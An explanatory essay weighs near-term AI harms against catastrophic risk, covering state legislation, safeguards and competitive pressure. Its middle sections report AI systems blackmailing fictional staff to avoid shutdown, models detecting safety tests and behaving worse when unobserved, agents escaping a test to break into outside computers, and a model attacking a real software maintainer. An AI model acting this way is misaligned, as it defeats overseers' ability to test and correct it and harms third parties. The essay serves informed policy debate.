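# Near-Term AI Harms, Catastrophic Risks, and Why Safety Rules Struggle Against Market Pressure

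## What is being ranked, and what makes a safeguard last

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does harm. Fraudsters use it, hiring software can discriminate, and chatbots' conversations with children about self-harm have led several American states to pass laws. Many researchers also fear that more capable systems could cause far greater harm. Governments and companies respond with safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as testing a model, limiting who can use it or delaying its release. People who work on AI policy disagree about which harms safeguards should address first and whether safeguards can last while companies and countries compete to build the most capable AI.

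Suppose a state legislature has time for one AI bill this session. One draft covers companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, and software that employers use to sort job applicants. It would require chatbot operators to respond when a user mentions self-harm, and employers to check whether the software rejects one group more often than another. The other draft covers the few companies that train the most powerful models. It would require them to test each model for dangerous abilities before release and pay outside auditors to check the results.

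Legislative time is scarce. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, about 12%, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every two years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, so a bill that doesn't pass in one session there has a long wait for the next.

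For policymakers, ranking risks means dividing money, staff and political effort among them, and the severity of each risk is only one consideration. A legislator who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than a biased hiring tool can still vote for the chatbot bill without contradiction. Each bill uses up floor time, enforcement money, expert staff and colleagues' goodwill, and the legislator has to weigh how much harm each would prevent for those resources. The attorney general's office may know how to bring a consumer-protection case but have nobody who can judge an AI audit. Other states may already regulate the same few companies, so another law would add little. One of the bills may have no chance of passing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also treats ranking as a matter of allocation, arguing that policymakers and researchers should give "the bulk of their time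 and energy" to more urgent risks while some research on the distant ones continues.

Real legislatures faced roughly this choice in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, of which 14 had become law by July 1. A handful of states considered bills on the most powerful models, and only Illinois was about to enact one. It would be easy to conclude that legislators thought chatbots the greater danger, but the figures don't establish that. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered a campaign of lawsuits against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome, and had marked out child safety as an area to leave alone. Brennen suspects that this influenced what the states passed. A chatbot bill was the politically cheaper one, whatever anyone thought of the risks. And the hiring half of the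 imaginary first bill would have done badly: Brennen reports a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, which is as present a harm as any. (California and New York passed both a chatbot law and a law on the most powerful models in 2025, so the choice is not always this stark.)

### Near-term, catastrophic and existential

Near-term harm is harm that AI systems already cause, or would cause with roughly their present abilities, such as when software rejects a woman's application because of her ethnicity. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass deaths or comparable damage, either because someone misuses a system or because its operators lose control of it. For example, terrorists might poison a city's water supply with a model's help. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.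 The standard example is an AI system that takes control and can never be shut down. Hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 about this kind of risk, specifically extinction. Some sources use the term more broadly. Brookings, for instance, applies "existential risk" to outcomes ranging from loss of control to extinction, though a company could briefly lose control of a system and suffer only financial losses.

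"Near-term" and "catastrophic" sound like opposite ends of one scale, but the first word is about time and the second about size. The older pair of labels, near-term and long-term, has the same trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that even a single paper could define "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the technology would have to be. They conclude that each label names a cluster of issues and mixes several dimensions, which a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* gives as capabilities, extremity, certainty and impact. For the legislator, three questions cover most of this: when will the harm come, how large will it be, and how certain is it? (Capabilities matter mainly through the first of these, since a harm that needs better AI has to wait until someone builds it.)

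A harm's size, certainty and timing can vary separately. The attack on the water supply would be very large and is very uncertain, but it need not be far off. Data centers are already harming the environment, and this harm is nearly certain, but Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that its impact is medium or low compared with that of an industry like construction. They also describe a society that gradually loses control of its water and power networks as these come to depend on AI. That harm fits neither label well. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that a two-way split has led researchers to neglect such cases in the middle.

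Corporate risk managers have a standard way to handle two of the three questions. They define a risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence, and they plot risks on a grid of likelihood against impact. Sætra and Danaher place AI risks on such a grid. They rate extinction through a runaway system as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They call these placements hypothetical, and someone who thinks runaway AI is likely can move it. They also acknowledge a deeper objection from some critics, who argue that choosing what to put on the grid is already political because it favors some people's concerns over others'.

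That grid leaves out time, which needs separate attention because judgments about how soon a harm could occur go out of date. In July 2025, Brookings based its ranking partly on the view that AI firms were "not very close" to building systems that could threaten humanity. AI has since advanced beyond the abilities that view assumed. Anyone who accepted the ranking for that reason needs to reassess it, even though the potential catastrophe is no larger than it was.

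### Three tests of durability

Whichever bill the legislature passes, the safeguard in it can still fail later. A durable safeguard meets three conditions:

1. It applies to every competitor, so that no company gains by being the one that does without it.
2. Someone detects a breach, and the breach costs the company something.
3. It survives a change of government or of market conditions.

A safeguard is either a binding rule or a voluntary commitment. A binding rule is a legal requirement with a penalty for breaking it, and a company cannot drop it on its own. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the company can change or drop without legal penalty.

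Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides an example of the second form. It had promised to delay models that could pose catastrophic risk, but it narrowed the promise in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new text, which commits the company to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise therefore lapses when rivals catch up, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Even before the change, it covered only Anthropic, and no law prevented the company from rewriting it.

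Customers can penalize a company where the law does not. At about the same time, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and within days its app was at the top of Apple's download charts. This is some evidence that the public rewards a company for sticking to its limits. But that quarrel with the Pentagon was highly visible, and downloads surged just after Anthropic had loosened its promise on delay, so customers don't seem to have minded the loosening much, if they noticed it.

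Binding rules can fail too. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI in high-stakes decisions such as hiring, with impact assessments and a legal duty of care. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that the legislature postponed the law, opponents challenged its constitutionality in federal court, the Department of Justice joined them, and a court order paused enforcement. On May 14, 2026 the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires notice and disclosure. Engine campaigns for startups and welcomes few of these rules, but these events are not in dispute. The original law would have covered all competitors in the state and carried penalties, but it never took effect.

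The Illinois bill is stronger on detection, since it requires annual outside audits of the most powerful models beginning in 2028. Its weak point is that it does nothing about developers with no business in Illinois. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, endorsed the bill on the theory that a few large states can set a standard that the rest of the market then follows. This may well work for companies that need customers in Illinois. An endorsement from a regulated company also raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Engine makes a similar complaint about the state laws on powerful models, arguing that they may suit the largest developers and burden the startups that build on those models.

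### Why companies drop safeguards they believe in

Part of the explanation is externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and are therefore left out of the market price. When a company sells an employer a cheap hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants, the buyer and seller both gain, and the applicants bear the loss. Sætra and Danaher list four standard ways a firm can respond to a risk: tolerate it, treat it by changing something, transfer it, or terminate the activity. Transferring the risk to someone else is "a nice option for corporations—not for society". Benefits can also go to outsiders. A developer that discovers how to stop models from explaining poisons, and publishes the method, pays for all of the research while its rivals share the gain. For both reasons, a company will tend to do too little safety work even if it has no competitors.

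Competition adds a different difficulty, the collective-action problem, in which each member of a group does what is sensible for itself and the group ends up where none of them wanted to be. Suppose two developers each have a model ready and believe that three more months of testing would be wise. If both wait, neither loses ground, but if only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Neither can rely on the other's word, so both release immediately. If this happens with every new model, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals might. Neither developer is reckless, and both would be better off under a common rule, which limits all competitors at once. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law while declining to follow it alone. The same goes for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so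 that safety work can keep up. Competition could in principle produce a race to the top instead, where one firm's safer practice pushes its rivals to match it. Formal models of competition include conditions under which to expect each outcome.

The military dispute partly fit this pattern. After Anthropic's refusal, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI said that it would supply its own models for use on classified networks. It says that it has many of the same worries as Anthropic, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for surveillance. If the critics are right, Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, and the military could still get much of what it wanted elsewhere.

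Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI laboratory Google DeepMind when Axios reported all this, has warned that such "race conditions" between nations as well as companies can drive reckless decisions. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies brought the race on themselves by stalling regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. That's a fair objection to the story of the two developers, which takes the absence of a common rule as given even though companies lobby over whether there will be one.

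### The industry in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the rocket company SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI. Only a few companies can afford to train these models. Anthropic told regulators that building frontier AI is among the most "capital-intensive endeavors in history", according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026).

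Much of the capital now comes from the stock market. SpaceX raised a record $75 billion in June 2026 in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Anthropic broke that record in November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (The Irish Times, *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO*, 2026). Google, whose parent company has been publicly traded for two decades, announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, June 2026).

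Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly 14 times that of a year earlier. Its net loss was $80.7 billion. ABC News takes the loss as a sign of how much the company spends, but Euronews' *Five things you need to know ahead of Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes "paper losses in the tens of billions", meaning accounting losses with no matching cash payment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors of safety risks, huge computing costs and fierce competition with OpenAI.

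It is unclear how far shareholders can push such a company to move faster. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Euronews adds that its structure gives shareholders little say. Axios thought the public-benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. It also doubted that one company would take the whole market, since most large investors will hold shares in all the main AI companies, though it expected momentum to matter "at the margins". If that is right, falling a few months behind would harm a developer but not ruin it.

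OpenAI has not yet gone public. Investors have put more than $180 billion into it, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. In September 2026 Altman, its chief executive, ruled out a listing that year and said it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety". This appears to be a frontier developer putting off a very large payday for safety, and Altman may have been sincere, but weak investor demand makes it hard to tell how much money the delay gave up. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) that by December OpenAI had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

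## The case for near-term harms first and the case for catastrophe first

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to ignore the other side's risks. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, puts present harms first. But Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in the group's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that they also take long-term risks seriously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe, but has also written at length about lost jobs.

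The two sides differ over which risks should get the strongest measures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes letting the government block the release of an AI model, but only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. For job losses, he proposes better statistics, incentives for employers to keep their staff and, if needed, long-term income support. Someone who puts near-term harms first would want more of the binding rules to address those harms.

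### Near-term harms first

People already harmed by AI can describe what happened to them and sue. On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

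The states still have to prove their case, but a court can read the conversations and order the defendant to change its chatbot. Researchers can then test whether the change worked by comparing how the chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager before and after. Nobody can run that comparison for a safeguard against catastrophe. If no catastrophe follows, the safeguard may have prevented it, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

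Job losses are harder to attribute to AI because economists have to infer the cause from employment figures, and their findings in 2026 were mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

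These findings can be reconciled, since AI could be reducing some entry-level hiring while leaving most people's jobs alone. But the Canadian result suggests that something other than AI is holding down youth hiring there, and anyone who looked only at jobs exposed to AI would wrongly attribute all of the weakness to AI. A comparison with peers, like the American one, partly guards against that mistake. Researchers can study the causes of near-term harm, but four years after ChatGPT's release they have not finished.

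Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe a similar difficulty in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). When a car fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media, they write, is extremely hard to attribute, and the research is still contested. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. The chatbot lawsuits look closer to the car case, while youth employment looks closer to social media.

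Remedies for many near-term harms already exist or need only modest invention. Before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, AlgorithmWatch examined chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation and found that they did not effectively recognize and protect regional candidates, a fault specific enough for a developer to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into giving up a password. A model that helps write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put the main defenses in email filters, browsers and staff training. These have improved over decades against human fraudsters and would also work against those who use AI.

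People on this side also distrust long forecasts. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that planning around a distant forecast is impractical in so fast a field, because "the unknowns grow exponentially" the further ahead one looks. They then ask how a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost any mental task, could drive humanity extinct. Species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and Richards and colleagues think none of these fits AI as it stands. People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, and a superintelligence would presumably notice that it needed people. That dependence would end only if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories, and robotics is far behind software. Each big step toward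 such an economy would give people a chance to see the danger growing and step in.

This argument applies only to extinction by an AI acting on its own, so it doesn't address most catastrophic risk. Richards and colleagues accept that misuse of AI could cause mass deaths without superintelligence, and a terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen doesn't need automated mines. Distance also becomes a weaker reason to discount the danger as time passes, and many of those who fear it now think it is close. The argument also relies on a forecast that robotics will stay well behind.

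Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better developed reason for putting catastrophe lower. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society as electricity did, through slow adoption by organizations that people run. They don't mean that it is trivial, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares it to the industrial revolution. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call a risk speculative when nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but it was either going to hit or not, and more measurements gave the answer. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that nobody can observe in advance. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts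 disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, speculative in the same way as the asteroid.

They also explain why they doubt it will happen. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An organization gives a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones, so a machine that followed orders dangerously literally would never be given control of anything important. If AI is normal in this sense, then entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, surveillance and the concentration of power become "far more important" than the catastrophes, because people and companies pursuing their own interests with AI's help can cause these harms without any malfunction.

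Loi and colleagues add a moral argument that would hold even if catastrophe could be forecast well. They hold that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can cancel a violation of someone's basic rights, so they reject expected-value calculations in which future lives always outweigh present harms. They also suggest that these calculations leave out slow routes to disaster. Rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave a society unable to coordinate against an existential threat. They acknowledge that this chain needs empirical research. The argument from rights is a good reason not to trade away a job applicant's claim to fair treatment for a tiny change in the odds of survival. It is weaker support for putting near-term harms first, since the people a catastrophe would kill also have rights, and governments have a duty to protect their lives.

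Those who put catastrophe first often reply that society will deal with near-term harms anyway. Victims sue, journalists investigate and regulators already watch over medicine and banking, so extra effort would do more good if directed at dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. This argument has some merit. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that most high-risk sectors are heavily regulated whether or not a firm uses AI.

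But it's too optimistic as a general rule. Florida sued OpenAI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Colorado's law on AI in hiring never took effect, although the harm is well known. A graduate who gets no interview because a firm now uses AI for its junior work can't sue, since the firm has broken no law. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, social media companies had market incentives that did not match the public's interests, and regulators were slow to act. Society tends to handle a harm when there is an identifiable culprit and a law that already fits, but much of what worries the near-term side has neither.

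### Catastrophe first

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published the one-sentence statement mentioned in the last section: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's highest award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Three of the four contributors to the *Noema* essay work at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, so the two camps have some contact. The statement doesn't mention AI's present harms, so it doesn't rank extinction above them. People who do rank extinction higher, or who think binding rules should address it first, rely mainly on three arguments.

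One argument for putting catastrophe first is that the loss may be permanent. When hiring software wrongly rejects older applicants, the employer can compensate them and replace the software. A teenager's suicide is irreversible, but after it, as after almost any harm, society can still mourn, investigate and change its rules. No society would be able to do all of this after extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines.

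Trial and error, the usual way to make a technology safe, would fail if the first error were fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that countries have had more than a century to develop standards for transport safety. They had that time because no crash ended the process. Amodei compares today's models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and wants an agency like the one that certifies aircraft. He thinks later models may be more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and may threaten humanity as a whole. The argument therefore applies fully to existential risk but only partly to other catastrophes. A country would survive a mass poisoning and tighten its rules afterwards, though a great many people would already have died.

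The remaining argument is that safeguards take years to build. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time, Amodei writes, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but those that wait for strong evidence may have no time left to act on it. Bengio has since urged safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to quit, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026).

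Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) complicates the case for an early start. He says that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the behavior researchers needed to study. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, researchers can build some of the important safeguards only once the danger is near, and then they have to build them fast. He now favors pacing because an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would be worth far more today than in 2023. His argument also implies that putting near-term harms first in 2023 may have set back safety research less than the catastrophe side supposes. The same argument doesn't apply to laws, because a legislature can start on those before the science is ready.

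In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei describes two main routes to mass deaths. The first is misuse. He argues that the people who could release a plague today rarely want to, because doing it takes years of training and discipline, and someone with those usually has a career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A model that could supply the missing expertise would remove the barrier for everyone else with the motive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the danger of bioweapons is real, but they don't think it is specific to AI, since information about such weapons is already widely available online. They would rely on controls over dangerous materials and equipment. Their reply works if information was never the main obstacle, but Amodei worries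 about a model that acts more like a patient tutor, which could answer questions and correct mistakes as a web page can't.

The other route is loss of control, on which Amodei takes a moderate view. He rejects the old argument that training will inevitably make an AI seek power, calling it a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof. He argues instead that developers grow models more than they build them and do not fully understand the results. Models have already lied, cheated and, in laboratory experiments, blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut them down. He expects some of these behaviors to be persistent and some to be destructive, and the same kind of fault can do more damage as models become more capable. He also doesn't expect well-behaved AIs to keep the bad ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may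 fail in similar ways.

This directly contradicts the story of the paperclip robot, which assumes that a system that does well in small matters will do well in large ones. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could identify some safety tests as tests. When its researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it did not identify its situation as a test, it behaved worse. A robot that can detect when its owners are testing it could earn responsibility that it shouldn't have. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection and call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They note that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. They may be right that the problem is solvable, but their argument about gradual adoption depends on someone solving it before organizations hand important decisions to AI.

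### Is catastrophe speculation?

The main objection to the case for catastrophe first is that it is speculative. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. An infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however improbable it is, so the wager ends reasoned debate. They also ask anyone who finds the risk plausible why we should not stop all AI research now. They suspect that most researchers would refuse to stop, and that this would show those researchers think the danger is remote.

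The comparison to Pascal's wager is fair when an argument relies on infinite losses. Bengio replied in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI Safety seriously* (2024) that it doesn't fit AI, because there is no good reason to think the probability is tiny. People can also fear a modest chance of a very large but finite disaster, as most people who buy fire insurance do. The essay's question about stopping is now dated, because the leader of a frontier developer no longer gives the answer that the essay treated as a sign of not taking the wager seriously. In September 2026 that leader, Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement, though he explicitly does not want to halt training, and his company would like to keep its commercial position while everyone slows down.

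A risk that is "speculative" in Narayanan and Kapoor's more careful sense isn't necessarily small either. The asteroid was a speculative risk at 2%, and astronomers responded by pointing more telescopes at it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project who take rapid progress seriously, objects to grouping risks as speculative and then giving the whole group low priority. The objection is reasonable, although Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty. The asteroid comparison fits AI less well on timing, because astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and knew their measurements would improve well before then. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe might happen, so the measurements could come too late.

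The objection is stronger against laws that restrict people's freedom than against concern about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In January, Amodei largely agreed. He wrote that a credible risk was enough for Anthropic to accept burdens itself, but that a law would also burden people who do not believe in the danger, so tougher rules should wait for stronger evidence. By the time of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought that evidence had arrived, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. It is reasonable to question whether a developer is the best judge of when the evidence is strong enough, but Amodei had at least said in advance that tougher rules should depend on it.

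### The incidents of 2026

That July, the catastrophe side gained a more concrete example to cite. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that the danger is agents with the same disregard for limits and greater ability. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. To its credit, the forecast is dated, and its earliest date is March 2027.

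In the same month, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Its staff later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attack did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In a third case, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

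A skeptic can attribute all of this to poor security practices. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the failures came from the laboratories' faulty testing environments rather than from models outsmarting their developers, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. This explains well how the models reached real targets, but it does little to explain why Mythos 5 attacked one. Better isolation would have contained the behavior without changing it, and learning that the target was real did not change it either. However, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for its test, so the result does not measure what ordinary customers would see. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement is real.

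Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely seen a crisis in the models' alignment with human intentions. The public record limits everyone's interpretation. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that Helen Toner, who directs a Georgetown University center on technology and security, wanted OpenAI to release far more detail about the Hugging Face case "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it".

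One version of the charge of speculation no longer holds, because in these incidents models did act against their developers' wishes outside the laboratory and harmed strangers. The incidents do not establish that the same tendency will lead to mass deaths. To conclude that, one must also believe that models' abilities will grow faster than people's control over them.

### Where the sides disagree about facts

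Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will ever fully settle a difference of worldview, and the argument from rights is indeed not about facts. Much of the rest is:

1. Whether AI will soon speed up its own development. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most of the work of building better AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates it from two further claims that people tend to accept or reject along with it, that superintelligence would quickly follow and that the world would then change very fast. Amodei says the speed-up began around the summer of 2026. Narayanan replied in September that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from faster progress, since people remain the bottleneck. He concedes that a fully closed loop could break human control, and thinks it a better target for regulation than the size of a model.

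2. How far AI can surpass people at tasks that matter for power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes both predictions. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That is impressive, though a gift to charity is not plainly against the giver's interests.

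3. How quickly new abilities change the world outside the laboratory. If companies, hospitals and armies take decades to adopt them, there is time to correct mistakes along the way. A dangerous model that escapes, or that a criminal uses, does not have to wait for anyone to adopt it.

4. Whether good behavior in tests and small tasks predicts good behavior when the stakes are high.

5. Whether defenses outside the model can keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws first. Amodei fears that in biology the attacker has the advantage.

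6. Whether a serious but survivable warning will come before an irreversible disaster, and leave enough time to act on it.

7. How much harm AI is doing now, and how much of it courts and existing laws will correct without new effort. The suits against OpenAI will help to answer this for chatbots. For young people's jobs, economists need several more years of data.

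## Whether the two kinds of risk compete for attention

Some people who put near-term harms first also argue that talk of catastrophe makes those harms worse. *Nature* published a leading version of this claim in a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The claim depends on talk of catastrophe drawing the limited attention of voters, editors and legislators away from near-term harms, and on those harms getting fewer laws and less money as a result.

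Each step can fail. People who become interested in extinction risk might take that attention from sports or tax policy and stay as interested in biased hiring software as before. A story about extinction might even make them curious about AI's other faults. Richards and colleagues argued in their *Noema* essay that risks compete because people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. But the problems they expected to lose attention were climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, which are all outside AI.

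### The premises of the distraction claim

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the version of the claim that is common in the press. In their reconstruction, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves.
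3. AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
4. Politicians write legislation about systems that do not exist yet.

A further premise links these effects to the conclusion, holding that if they occur, they distract from present harms. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so at least one of the critics has a side in this debate.)

The premise about investment is weak. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the money and the fear. The premise about executives has a similar problem. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, but by playing down the risks. As for politicians, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, whose governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and signed several on deepfakes (realistic fabricated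 images and recordings).

The premise that companies direct discussion toward the future looks stronger now than it did in 2025, when Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that they do so consistently. A year later, Amodei reserved the toughest of his proposed rules for harms that mostly lie ahead. That is not evidence that anyone paid less attention to job losses as a result. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters may demand more of it.

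Swoboda and colleagues partly concede the linking premise. For example, a developer might remove biased and toxic material from its training data to reduce present harms, and someone worried about existential risk might think that a waste of effort. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, which doesn't rule out some distraction.

### What happens to individuals

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe reduces people's concern about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom). They assigned each participant either to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control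 group that read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI could cause the outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

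| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
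| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
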